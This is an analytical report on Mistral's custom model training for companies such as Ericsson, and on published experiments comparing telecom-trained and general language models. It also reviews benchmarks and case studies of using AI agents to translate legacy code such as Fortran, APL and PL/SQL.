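Another benefit is that the model stays the same. Salamanca described companies whose products, built on a closed model, crashed when a new release was wordier. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) gives 31 October 2026 as the date Mistral deprecated the model in favour of Large 4, less than eleven months after its release. A customer that has downloaded Large 3 can keep using it for as long as its machines last. This is valuable to a company whose products stay in service for decades, though the customer has to repeat the custom training to benefit from the better base model.

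Digital Matters concludes that running Mistral's general model, Large 4, oneself makes sense when data cannot leave the company, but not as a way to save money. It estimates that a rented eight-processor server would have to produce 17,000 tokens a second, day and night, to match the $2.10 per million output tokens that Mistral charges for the model over the internet. Cornelißen reports a measured speed of 161 tokens a second for Large 4, so the server would have to generate roughly a hundred answers at once without a break. An engineering department that is quiet at night would probably not sustain that load.

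Ownership of the finished weights is less clear than Mistral's marketing suggests. Mistral promises models that customers can "own, customize, and control", and Mistral AI's *Custom model training* describes them as "co-trained, and run by you". But a customer could have the weights on its own server without the legal right to use them after the contract ends, train them further or pass them to a subsidiary. Mistral's public descriptions of Forge do not include contract terms on these rights, and Ericsson's contract is private.

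The base model's licence also matters, because it can carry over to anything built on the model. Mistral released Small 4 and the whole Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets a company do nearly anything with them. Large 4 has Mistral's own, more restrictive licence. Cornelißen explains that it permits internal use, changes, further training and most commercial use without a fee. A company needs a separate agreement if it or an affiliate sells access to models as a service, meaning that outsiders can reach the model over the internet and largely control its input. Ericsson could therefore use Large 4 for an internal coding assistant, and could probably build it into a network product with fixed functions. It is less certain that the licence would allow a product in which operators could type whatever they liked, because it does not define how much control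 is too much.

Mistral AI's licence conditions can be much stricter. One licence for a coding model gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue, and the same restriction applies to any model derived from it. These companies need a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse. Ericsson's sales are nearly 20 billion kronor a month, or around $2 billion, about a hundred times the limit. The terms for its customized Codestral are unknown, but if they resemble these, Ericsson's control of the model depends on its agreement with Mistral, not on the weights being downloadable.

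### What the customer still depends on

Forge customers that train on their own processors pay Mistral a licence fee and for any optional services, but not for computing. Mistral has not published the amounts. Salamanca presented the scientists who work alongside the customer's staff as something competitors don't offer. They may well be the most useful part of the package, because few manufacturers employ people who have trained a large model. Their involvement also weakens the claim that Mistral sees nothing, since a scientist who helps clean a company's code or works out why the model keeps mistranslating it will presumably have to look at some of that code.

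A fair test of control is whether the customer can later manage without Mistral's staff. Mistral says it has more than ten joint AI centres inside its customers' companies, which it builds to foster "long-term independence". If Ericsson's staff learn to run the training, they can adapt the next base model themselves. Ericsson would have a working model that it cannot easily update if that knowledge stays with Mistral's staff and in its software. Mistral also has less reason to help customers become independent quickly because it charges a fee for Forge.

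The processors are American whichever option the customer chooses. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres, but it used 3,800 Nvidia processors. The hardware that Digital Matters lists for running the model comes from Nvidia or its American rival AMD. A European company that uses Mistral avoids having an American AI developer read its code or withdraw a model, but it still needs American chips whenever it expands. An export restriction or a shortage would affect it like any other buyer, though machines it had already bought would keep running.

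A customer also depends on the quality of Mistral's models, unless it can use another developer's. In March, Forge worked only with Mistral's models, although Salamanca said it would later support other open-source models. In August 2026, Mistral decided to host other developers' models, which gives companies that rent its computing more choice. The decision may also be a sign that Mistral expects to earn money from customers who prefer a competitor's model. But hosting a model is much simpler than training it, so the decision does not by itself mean that a Forge customer can switch to another developer's model.

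Large 4 is well behind the best closed models. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainers of a software project would accept an agent's change, Cornelißen reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 46% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Large 4 narrowly leads the other open models in that comparison. A company that chooses Mistral for control therefore starts with a model that is weaker at programming, and custom training has to make up the difference before it brings any advantage.

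### The objection that few companies need this

Most companies could probably get what they need more cheaply with retrieval. *Own Your Intelligence*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that full training requires processors, well-organized internal data and a long commitment, and that most companies lack at least one. Retrieval puts the relevant manual and a few sample translations into the model's input without training, so the company can switch to a better model the day it comes out.

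Retrieval is cheaper relative to training than one might expect. Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens of input, roughly 100,000 lines of code at ten tokens a line. At the prices Cornelißen gives, sending it a 200,000-token language manual costs 14 cents the first time and 1.4 cents each time after that, as long as the server keeps the processed text stored. Consulting the manual a hundred times while translating a module would therefore cost an agent's operator about $1.50. The output and the rest of the input cost extra, but a training project would have to be very cheap to compete on price alone.

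Salamanca conceded that existing models "can get you very far", but said some customers have problems that "no MCP server would ever solve". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and documents, so she was arguing that access to information cannot replace training. She added that agents also need training, for instance to reason in the way a particular kind of task requires.

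Her argument is most convincing for a private language like Ericsson's. A manual gives the rules of a language, but programmers also pick up habits from reading thousands of examples, and a model trained on millions of lines can draw on all of them without a search program having to find the right ones. However, Salamanca gave no comparison with a strong general model that had the manual in its input. Experiments elsewhere have measured gains from training on telecom material, and Ericsson has run its own fine-tuning study, but the gain for its private language is not public.

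A company can test fairly cheaply whether full custom training is worthwhile. Before paying for it, the company can give a general model the manual and fifty old modules, count how many translations pass their parity tests, and then repeat the test with a lightly fine-tuned model. Suppose, using invented figures, that the full project costs €2 million and an engineer's hour costs €100. To break even, custom training has to save 20,000 hours more than the cheaper method, or about twelve years of one person's work. A manufacturer migrating several million lines of code might save that much, but one with 50,000 lines almost certainly would not.

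## Experiments comparing telecom-trained and general models

Ericsson and Mistral expect a model with extra training on telecom material to do Ericsson's work better than a general one. Neither has published a test of this, so the nearest evidence comes from researchers who trained and tested other models, mostly using public telecom material. In nearly all of their experiments, the training improved the model. It is less clear whether a small trained model also beats the strongest general models, and the answer depends on details of the tests.

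### What the GSMA tests ask

Much of this research uses tests that the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, has collected. Its current suite has 16,866 items in seven tests, including TeleQnA's 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

In *TeleQnA*, Maatouk, Ayed and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3.5 to write questions from about 25,000 pages of standards and research papers. A second copy of GPT-3.5 answered each question using the source passage, and the researchers dropped the question if the two copies' answers differed. Telecom experts reviewed the rest. Here is an invented example of a standards question: "Which interface carries control messages between a 5G base station and the core network?" The answer is N2, and the wrong options could be N3, N11 and N26, which are real interfaces with other purposes. A model can answer this from memory without being able to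 write software that uses the interface.

TeleLogs tests fault diagnosis. In *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025) simulated a phone downloading data in a car driving through a 5G network. When the download speed falls below 600 megabits a second, the model must pick one of eight causes for the drop, using a second-by-second log and a table of antenna settings.

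In the published example, a phone in a moving car is using cell 919 when its data speed drops to 0.14 megabits a second. Two seconds later it switches to cell 737, and the data speed soon climbs above 1,000 megabits a second. The car never exceeds 34 km/h, so the option "faster than 40 km/h" is wrong. The antenna is less than 100 metres away, which rules out excessive distance, and a single switch between cells does not count as frequent switching. The correct answer is that a neighbouring cell offered a higher data speed, so the phone should have moved to it sooner.

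TeleYAML asks for a configuration file instead of a choice between options. According to the GSMA, it has 300 requests about the core of a 5G network, covering the core's own functions, its subscribers and its slices (virtual networks with guaranteed properties). Suppose an operator asks for a slice in Paris for 1,000 users with a delay of at most 10 milliseconds. The model would have to write something like this:

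```
slice:
  type: 2
  area: Paris
  max_users: 1000
  max_delay_ms: 10
```

The request and the field names are invented, but the 3GPP standards do use 2 as the code for low-delay slices and 1 for ordinary broadband. If the model writes 1, the file still has a valid format but specifies the wrong kind of slice. *Intent Translation for IoT* (2026), an IETF draft on the same kind of task, cites TeleYAML for this difficulty and concludes that fluency in language is not enough and that software must check the file after the model writes it.

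The other tests are narrower. In 3GPP-TSG, the model reads an excerpt from a 3GPP document and identifies which of 16 working groups is responsible for the document. TeleMath consists of calculations, and TeleTables has questions about tables in the specifications. ORANBench covers the O-RAN standards, which let operators mix radio equipment from different suppliers. srsRANBench has multiple-choice questions about the source code of srsRAN, an open-source mobile network program. This test is the closest of the seven to Ericsson's project, but the model only has to recognize what code does.

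### The GSMA results from late 2025 to OTel 2.0

In late 2025, Powell, who directs the GSMA's AI work, reported the results of version 2.0 of the benchmarks in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*. General models from the leading developers did best overall, but a smaller model, Google's open-weight Gemma fine-tuned by AT&T, scored highest on TeleLogs. Even the top models scored under 30 on TeleYAML. Powell concluded that operators should combine large general models with specialized components. The TeleLogs result supports this, although it is a single win on a simulated task.

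On 2 March 2026 the GSMA (2026) launched Open Telco AI, which added training data, models and the current seven-test leaderboard. The ranking no longer includes TeleYAML, the one test in which a model had to produce a file that a network could use. Every model had done badly on it. The GSMA also offers simulated 5G networks in which an agent can change settings and repair faults. These would be a harder and more realistic test, but they don't count towards the ranking either.

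AT&T contributed OTel, a family of open models, to the launch. In *OTel*, Tavakkoli, Paulk and colleagues (2026) trained 17 language models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters on telecom data. The share of correct answers rose by 3.7 to 10 percentage points. The gains may have been modest because each question came with a relevant passage, so the models didn't have to remember much. The questions came from the same collection as the training data, and another language model marked the answers.

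The same team also trained search models, which find the passage. The gains were much larger, between 9.6 and 60.2 points on a standard measure of ranking quality. A company that already uses retrieval might therefore gain more from training its search model than from training its language model.

Data quality also had a large effect. A search model trained on one portion of the raw data ranked the right passage first 71.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% when trained on another portion. The team discarded about 70% of its 1.1 million raw examples. A company with decades of documents in mixed formats should expect to do similar work.

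In July 2026 AT&T released OTel 2.0, a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 further trained on 400 billion telecom tokens. Powell's *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* reported that it entered the leaderboard in first place and that the top three models all had telecom training. Powell gave no scores, so the size of the lead is unclear. OTel 2.0 is a poor guide to what Ericsson can expect, because it was trained on about 4,000 times as much data as ten million lines of old code would provide.

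### TelecomGPT-R1, stage by stage

An August 2026 experiment is more useful for judging a company project because it used far less data and reported the effect of each training stage. In *TelecomGPT-R1*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3.5-9B, a general open-weight model with nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 67,427 examples and then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning, all on one server with eight processors. About half the examples concerned 3GPP and O-RAN specifications. The rest covered general telecom knowledge, calculations, source code and fault diagnosis.

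The finished model averaged 82.1% on the seven GSMA tests, against 71.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 73.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3GPP-TSG | 32.4 | 71.0 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| ORANBench | 68.4 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
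| srsRANBench | 77.0 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 84.7 |
| TeleLogs | 37.9 | 42.0 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
| TeleMath | 15.4 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| TeleQnA | 77.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| TeleTables | 67.3 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| Average | 53.7 | 75.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |

Fine-tuning added about 21 points, with the largest gains on 3GPP-TSG and TeleMath. This figure is approximate because the untrained model's scores come from a follow-up paper, in which the team may have run the tests slightly differently. Reinforcement learning added another 6.9 points, mostly from a 33-point rise on TeleLogs, while scores on ORANBench and TeleTables fell slightly.

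The order of the stages matters because this kind of reinforcement learning compares a group of answers to the same question. Each answer earns a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes it more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, R equals the mean for every answer, so the model learns nothing from the question. This will often happen when a model lacks the relevant telecom facts, and fine-tuning supplies enough of them for some answers to be right. Wang and colleagues also used DAPO, which skips groups whose rewards are all the same and replaces them with other questions. With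 GRPO, a similar method that keeps those groups, the average reached only 77.2%.

The form of the training examples also affected the scores. When the team fine-tuned on bare answers, the model scored 35.4% on TeleLogs and 42.2% on TeleMath. Examples with reasoning in a style suited to each subject raised this to 42% and 68%. Examples with generic reasoning from a single model raised it further, to 59% and 72%, but after reinforcement learning the model trained on them ended up behind on both tests. A company that compared training sets only after fine-tuning could easily pick the wrong one.

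### How much of the lead is real

TeleTables accounts for most of the 9-billion-parameter model's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without it, the model averages 81.5% and Gemini 80.2%, so the lead shrinks from 6.5 points to 1.3. In September, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up, also called *TelecomGPT-R1*, and stated in a note under the results that their models took TeleTables in an "Easy" setting. The general models from other developers apparently did not. Even a four-billion-parameter Qwen model without telecom training scores 77.7% in the follow-up, so Gemini's 48% would be very odd if it had taken the same version. The 86% scored by the 9-billion-parameter model in August almost certainly comes from the easier setting too.

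A gap of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. The general models' scores on four of the tests are all whole numbers, which is consistent with 100 questions per test, and the GSMA offers a short version of its suite with 1,700 questions in total. If these four tests had 100 questions each, a score near 80% would have a standard error of 4 points.

Other trained models have a more convincing lead. The September paper introduces a 27-billion-parameter TelecomGPT-R1, which averages 89.6%, and lists an AT&T model with only 8.3 billion parameters at 86.0%. Without TeleTables, both average about 90%, ten points above Gemini. Wang and colleagues classify the AT&T model as closed and internal, so outsiders have a harder time checking whether its training data contained test questions.

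The training data for TelecomGPT-R1 is better documented, and much of it closely resembles the tests. The team trained the model to match 3GPP material to working groups, which is the task in 3GPP-TSG. They also trained it to answer questions about srsRAN's source code and to diagnose why a download speed had fallen below 600 megabits a second. For the September version, the team removed training items that exactly matched a test item, but near-copies may have remained. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of general ability in telecoms.

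Wang and colleagues trained models on one subject at a time and found that the gains stayed mostly within that subject, while some other skills got worse. Only training on a mixture of subjects improved performance in all of them. So a model trained on 3GPP specifications probably won't translate old code any better, and Ericsson would need training data for code translation. Mistral's reported work fits this finding, since it customized a coding model for that task.

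Another weakness of TeleLogs is that two small models trained on it owed part of their skill to the layout of the questions. Sana and colleagues found that these models got 11% and 12% right before training, no better than guessing among eight options, and about 87% after it. When the researchers shuffled the options and the order of the tables, their scores fell to 76% and 78%. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, fell only from 96% to 93%.

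But the whole test comes from one simulator, and a model can learn the simulator's rules. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the general model GPT-5.5 chose the wrong cause because it did not check a threshold for the antenna's tilt, which their own model had learned to check. A general model given the same list of thresholds in its input might also have found the cause. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy on TeleLogs and a second 5G dataset with a framework that ties the model's reasoning to network evidence and telecom knowledge. This suggests that the diagnostic procedure matters as well as the training.

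The Qwen models without telecom training may also look worse than they are. They scored 15.4% on TeleMath, far below the 45% of Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that isn't known for its mathematics. The September tests capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and Qwen3.5 may have hit that limit before reaching an answer. If so, part of the large gain on TeleMath came from learning to finish within the limit.

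Despite these problems, the September paper has an encouraging result for companies with little data. The nine-billion-parameter model's score rose from 53.7% to 62.2% with only 1% of the full training set, or 924 examples and 125 questions for reinforcement learning. It reached 74.1% with 10% of the set and 83.4% with all of it. A four-billion-parameter model trained on the full set also beat a 27-billion-parameter model without this training by more than 15 points. A few thousand good examples may therefore be enough to find out whether a larger project is worth the money.

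### Training or a document in the input

Most of these tests require a model to answer from memory, but an engineer can look things up. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference with 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in 3GPP specifications. One asks for the subcarrier spacing (the gap between neighbouring radio frequencies) of a reference channel called G-FR2-A3-11. The answer, 60 kHz, is in one cell of the table. Other questions require a calculation over many rows.

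The researchers put the questions to each model twice, first with only the name of the table and then with the table itself in the input. They also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 3GPP documents. Each model answered 16 times, and its most frequent answer counted:

| Model | Without the table | With the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.0% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, telecom-trained | 58.0% | 65.0% |
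| GPT-OSS-120B, general | 40.6% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, general | 39.4% | 92.6% |

When the models answered from memory, the small telecom-trained model beat every general model in the experiment, including one 17 times its size. When the table was included in the input, the trained model fell far behind. Even Qwen3-4B, a general model that is smaller than the trained one but better at step-by-step reasoning, scored 88.6%. If a search program can find the necessary facts in written sources, a company would do better to spend its money on a strong general model and good retrieval.

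The experiment may understate the value of telecom training for two reasons. The researchers always supplied the right table, but a real search program sometimes fetches the wrong one. They also trained an old and fairly weak model. Training improved that model by 16 points even when it had the table, but the researchers did not test a strong reasoning model with both telecom training and the table. Retrieval also left some errors that training might fix. Qwen3-32B answered 94.7% of simple look-ups correctly, but only 62.5% of questions that combined several conditions.

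Wang and colleagues found the same lack of facts when they made their training data. They asked strong general models, including GPT-5.4, to explain why a given working group was the right answer. Even with the answer in the prompt, the models produced an acceptable explanation for only about half the questions. The team then identified the missing fact in each failed case and added it to the prompt. Every question then got at least one acceptable explanation, so the models could do the reasoning once they had the facts. But neither retrieval nor training can supply the undocumented decisions in old code.

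### Diagnosing a fault and fixing it

*TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on tasks closer to an engineer's daily work. The researchers, at Ericsson's Chinese competitor ZTE, drew on product manuals and records of AI agents working in commercial networks. Before accepting an optimization as a reference answer, they applied it in the live network and checked that performance improved. Senior engineers then reviewed the steps. This makes the answers more realistic than those from a simulator.

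All eight models recognized what an engineer was asking for in more than 92% of cases. Qwen3-235B was the best at diagnosing faults, with 71.5% correct, but it scored only 4.7% when it had to produce the repair. The highest repair score was 30.7%, from ByteDance's Doubao-pro. In one example, about a base station alarm, the models had descriptions of 23 tools they could use, but instead they wrote general advice or invented commands that would not run.

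The marking probably exaggerates the failure. A repair had to match the reference answer exactly, so a different one that would also have worked presumably earned nothing. But the drop from diagnosis to repair is so large that strict marking probably doesn't explain all of it, and a network can't execute general advice. The result gives Ericsson a reason to judge a coding agent by whether its programs compile and pass their tests, and not just by how well it explains the old code.

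TeleCom-Bench also includes questions about the features and operation of particular products, which resemble Ericsson's internal documents more than the public standards do. Models scored between 22.6% and 73.0% on the questions about wireless products, and one with 32 billion parameters narrowly beat one with 235 billion. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that exposure to suppliers' documentation matters more than size. That interpretation supports giving a model such documents, but they tested no telecom-trained model, so their results can't show whether training would work better than retrieval.

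### Mistral's models and newer general models

The comparisons for TelecomGPT-R1 and TeleCom-Bench do not include any Mistral model. AT&T did train Mistral 3 on telecom material, as one of the base models for OTel. But Tavakkoli and colleagues tested the resulting models only on questions from their own collection, so there are no GSMA test scores to compare with those of other models. Mistral Large 4 came out after all of these papers, so its performance on telecom tasks is unknown.

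The general models in the comparisons are also out of date. Developers have since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest general models in the September results. General models have been improving quickly on these tasks. In July 2025, the best general model that Sana and colleagues tried on TeleLogs, an open one with 32 billion parameters, got 34%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger system, later got 82%. A custom model's lead may therefore not last unless the company repeats the training.

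These results may understate how much training could improve Ericsson's code translation. General models have seen at least some of 3GPP's public specifications, and they already score about 85% on TeleQnA. They would start much lower on Ericsson's internal language, which Salamanca said was new to them, so training would have more room to help. Measuring that gain requires tests on code, because a model that can pick the right answer from five options may still be unable to write a program that runs.

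## Experiments and case reports on translating legacy code

Researchers can check translated code more directly than a model's telecom knowledge, because they can run the code alongside the old program and compare the outputs. In such tests, current models translate short functions in common languages well but rarely produce a whole working program on their own. For a project like Ericsson's, it therefore matters how much the translations improve with tests, examples and human review.

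### Why a system is harder than a function

Suppose a program has 200 functions and a model translates each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. On average, ten functions will be wrong, and nobody knows which ones. To have an even chance of translating all 200 correctly, the model would have to get each function right 99.65% of the time.

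If tests expose nine out of ten wrong functions and someone repairs those, the error rate per function drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of a flawless program rises to 37%. Real errors aren't independent, though, because a model that mistranslates a construct once tends to mistranslate it everywhere. These repeated errors are easier to fix once an engineer notices the pattern.

Functions also depend on each other. If the old version of a function returned 0 for a missing subscriber and the new one reports an error, every function that calls it has to change too. *DepWareTrans* (2026) compares translating one file at a time with translating batches of files that depend on each other. For commons-text, a public text-processing library, the batches all compiled and passed their tests. With single files, 29% compiled and 8% passed, even though the model received the error messages. For an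 industrial program, translating in batches succeeded in under 8% of cases without error messages and in 100% with them.

Many old programs keep global state, which is data that any part of the program can read or change. The same function call may then return different results, and a model given only that function cannot predict which. New code must also fit the company's own libraries, which no public model was trained on. Where tests and documentation are missing, the old program's behaviour is the only specification, and someone has to separate intended behaviour from bugs.

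### Short programs, and the value of an error message

In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open-weight models on short programs, mostly from programming contests. One was an early, 22-billion-parameter version of Codestral, the coding model that Mistral has customized for Ericsson. The models translated programs from Go, Java or Python into another of those three languages, or into C# or Rust.

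Codestral translated 56.3% of the programs correctly. Mixtral, a general Mistral model with about twice as many parameters, translated 23.1% correctly, which suggests that training on code mattered more than size. Codestral then had one chance to repair each failed translation, using the compiler's error message or the failed test. This fixed about a third of the failures and raised its success rate to 70.3%.

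The software that processed the model's output also had a large effect on the score. Codestral often added explanations to its code, which a compiler rejects. When the researchers removed only the formatting marks around the code, Codestral scored 23.7%. More than half of its correct translations would have counted as failures because of the added explanations. A company that gets a poor result from a model should check for this kind of problem before blaming the model.

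Larger models do much better on such tasks. In *TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a test with 1,000 short tasks in C++, Java and Python, Anthropic's Claude 4 with extended reasoning translated 95.5% correctly. Mistral AI calls translating syntax "a largely solved task", which is about right for short programs in popular languages.

### A rare language

It is less true of rare languages. Ramadan, Borchani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code*, translated APL into C# for the software company SimCorp. APL is a language from the 1960s that expresses calculations on whole tables of numbers in a few special symbols. One line of APL can check whether a number, a list or a table contains certain values. In C#, a programmer has to write a separate version for each combination of inputs, and the paper lists eight for this example. Some models could hardly process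 APL text. The software that splits text into tokens for one older DeepSeek model had no token for APL's division sign and replaced it with a marker for an unknown character.

The researchers tested the models on 49 functions from production code. They fine-tuned the open-weight Gemma model on 1,066 examples and used the two closed models as they were. The table shows the percentage of functions that passed all their tests:

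| Help given to the model | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.8 | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| Types of the inputs and outputs | 57.1 | 51.0 | 46.9 |
| Types and a description in English | 59.2 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Types, description and up to five repairs | 79.6 | 71.4 | 77.6 |

A small program produced the C# types from comments that APL programmers had written above their functions. This step took little work and more than doubled the scores of GPT-5 and Gemma. A company with its own programming language could do the same if its programmers left similar comments.

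The results in the last row are probably inflated. For each repair, the model received the expected outputs of the tests it had failed, and the same tests appear to have determined the final score. A model could therefore adjust its program to match those outputs without implementing the general rule correctly. Claude and Gemma also differ by only one function out of 49.

Even so, the result is encouraging for Mistral's approach, because an open-weight model that a company can run itself matched a strong closed model of its time. The researchers did not test Gemma without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuning contributed. With more training examples, the share of programs that compiled rose quickly, while the share that passed all tests rose slowly. Most of the errors left after the repairs were in programs that ran normally but gave wrong answers, which the researchers attribute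 to the model misinterpreting what the APL code was meant to do. Ericsson's internal language is probably harder to translate, since APL at least has public manuals and examples.

### A company's own libraries

Two studies used the same system at a large Dutch financial institution, which is moving it to Java. The system has about 2.5 million lines of PL/SQL, a language for programs that run inside a database, and lacks consistent documentation.

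*Leveraging LLMs for Automated Translation of Legacy Code* (Solovyeva, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on only ten short files, which engineers had already translated into Java. The model translated each file using the others as examples. The success rate was the share of the generated code that could stay unchanged multiplied by the share of tests it passed. It averaged 42.5% with all nine other files in the prompt and 50% with only the most similar ones. That change raised one file's rate from 26% to 87% but lowered another's from 40% to 10%. Choosing similar examples seems to help more than including more of them, though ten files are too few to settle much.

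Moti, Soudani and van der Kogel (2026), in *LegacyTranslate*, repeated the attempt with 68 files, averaging about 100 lines, and a coding model with 14 billion parameters. They ran the results inside the institution's real Java framework:

| Method | Compiled | Passed the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 0% | 0% |
| With three random examples | 1.5% | 0% |
| With three similar examples | 45.6% | 30.9% |
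| With similar examples, library search and repairs | 52.9% | 33.8% |

Without examples, the model wrote ordinary Java that did not use the framework's classes, so none of it compiled. Giving it similar examples accounted for most of the improvement. The last step searched a list of 80 library functions for those the code needed, then had the model revise its code using the compiler's messages. With this step, five more files compiled and two more passed.

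Moti and colleagues used a small, old model, and a current agent that can open the library's source code would surely do better than 34%. The more lasting lesson is that a company may have to translate the first few dozen modules by hand, choosing ones that resemble the rest of the system. Human engineers wrote all the examples in the study, and such examples are scarce at the start of a migration.

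### Whole programs without a human

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents 20 complete open-source programs to migrate. Seven tasks were language rewrites, such as C to Rust, of programs with 4,400 to 39,800 lines of code. The others replaced a framework, a platform or build tools. An agent had 6 to 30 hours and no human help.

A migration had to pass three checks. First, a language model checked whether the agent had replaced the old technology, because an unchanged copy of the old program would pass the other two checks. The new program then had to match the old one on thousands of fixed tests. Finally, six other agents each had an hour to find an input that made the two programs behave differently.

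Only 28 of the 520 attempts passed all three checks, including 4 of the 182 language rewrites. Of the 340 attempts that really replaced the old technology, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but only 26% (88 attempts) passed them all. Eighteen attempts failed just one test. The checking agents found a difference in 60 of the 88 that passed every fixed test.

These differences were small but could cause trouble. The original version of one program, which reads configuration files, recognized "21:59:43,10" as a time despite the comma in place of a decimal point, but the new version treated it as ordinary text. Nobody had written a test for this, because the behaviour came from the old language's standard library, not the program itself. Network software that has to work with phones from many makers could easily depend on similar details.

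The benchmark is stricter than most companies would be, because a migration scores zero if it fails a single test, even one an engineer could fix in an afternoon. The totals also include weak models and cheap settings. With its best setting, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 5 of 20 tasks, at about $75 per task, and Anthropic has since released a newer version. *XStack* (2026) reports better results for the same model on machine-learning code, with 12 of 20 programs migrated. However, all the agents together passed only 30 of 140 attempts, and the judges rejected almost half of the results that the automatic tests had accepted.

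Agents in 2026 can therefore do most of a migration for very little money, but they can't yet reliably do the last 1%, which a carrier-grade system also needs.

### Correct but slow

Base-station code has to meet timing deadlines, so the speed of the translated code matters too. Gong and colleagues measured it using inputs large enough to expose slow programs. One task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The original C++ program is fast because it keeps halving even numbers inside its main loop. When the model CodeLlama translated the program into Python, it moved the halving outside the loop. With small numbers, its version and an efficient translation both took 0.02 seconds. With two numbers above two billion, CodeLlama's version took 11.2 seconds, while the efficient translation still took 0.02.

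Across 28 models, 23.5% of the correct translations needed more than twice the time or memory of the best translation of the same task. In two thirds of the cases the researchers examined by hand, the model had chosen a poor equivalent in the new language. For example, it might replace a Java table that finds an entry almost immediately with a C++ table whose look-ups slow down as it grows. More accurate models did not write faster code, and prompting for efficient code helped only a little.

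The 23.5% figure is probably too high for ordinary code, because Gong and colleagues kept only tasks whose translations differed in speed or memory use. They also compared the translations with each other, not with the original program. But their tasks ran on one processor without outside communication, while a base station has to handle many phones at once, so its code can slow down in more ways.

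If a scheduler took twice as long to run after translation, it could miss every deadline, so its tests have to measure its running time on the real hardware with a full load of phones.

### Mistral's Fortran project

The most detailed public account of how Mistral migrates old code comes from its project for a European energy operator. The program simulates an underground reservoir and has 300,000 lines of Fortran 77. Mistral moved 40,000 of them to C++. The program had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments.

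Mistral AI built the parity tests before translating any code. Its engineers added routines that save the Fortran program's data at points the operator's reservoir engineers helped choose. A test then loads the saved data into the C++ program, runs the new code and compares its numbers with the Fortran program's. The tests cover intermediate points as well as the final result, so an error shows up near where it occurs.

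One of the published examples calculates the density of gas in each cell of the reservoir. The program has a table with the density at certain pressures and the slope, which is how fast the density changes with pressure. It estimates the values in between:

density = table density + slope × (pressure − table pressure)

In the run that Mistral shows, the Fortran program saved a density of 42.71834, so the C++ function has to return the same number. Mistral does not give the inputs, but these invented ones produce that result:

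| Table pressure | Table density | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 40.00000 | 1.35917 |
| 60 | 53.80000 | 1.40000 |

At a pressure of 52, the program uses the row for 50 and calculates 40 + 1.35917 × 2 = 42.71834. If the translation used the next row by mistake, it would calculate 53.8 + 1.4 × (52 − 60) = 42.6. A person checking that number would probably accept it, since it is off by only 0.3%, but the parity test rejects it.

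The example also shows how testing a single cell can miss a difference. In the published Fortran code, another part of the program chooses the table row, and the routine then uses that row for every cell. The C++ function looks up the row for each pressure. The programs agree on the first cell, but for a second cell with a pressure of 63, the Fortran routine still uses the row for 50 and gets 40 + 1.35917 × 13 = 57.66921, while the C++ function uses the row for 60 and gets 53.8 + 1.4 × 3 = 58. The C++ result is probably the better estimate, but it does not match the Fortran result, so an engineer would have to decide which behaviour the operator wants. Mistral simplified the code for publication, so the real program may not have this problem. However, global data makes such differences easy to introduce, and only a test with several cells would reveal them.

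To document the Fortran code, Mistral's engineers next wrote a program that drew it as a tree showing which routine calls which. They then started more than a hundred agents to describe the routines, beginning with those that call no others and working upwards, so that an agent could build on existing descriptions. The agents could search the old PDFs. Another agent reviewed each description and ordered corrections.

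The translation took three attempts. First, Mistral assigned one agent to each Fortran routine and let the agents work alone for a week. The resulting C++ program worked, but it kept the structure of the Fortran code. The global data was still global, and the code still jumped from place to place instead of using loops. The program would have been as hard for the operator to maintain as the old one. Hong and colleagues saw the same problem when agents moved a C program to Rust. Five attempts passed every fixed test but failed the first check, because the Rust code copied the C code statement by statement and gained none of Rust's safety.

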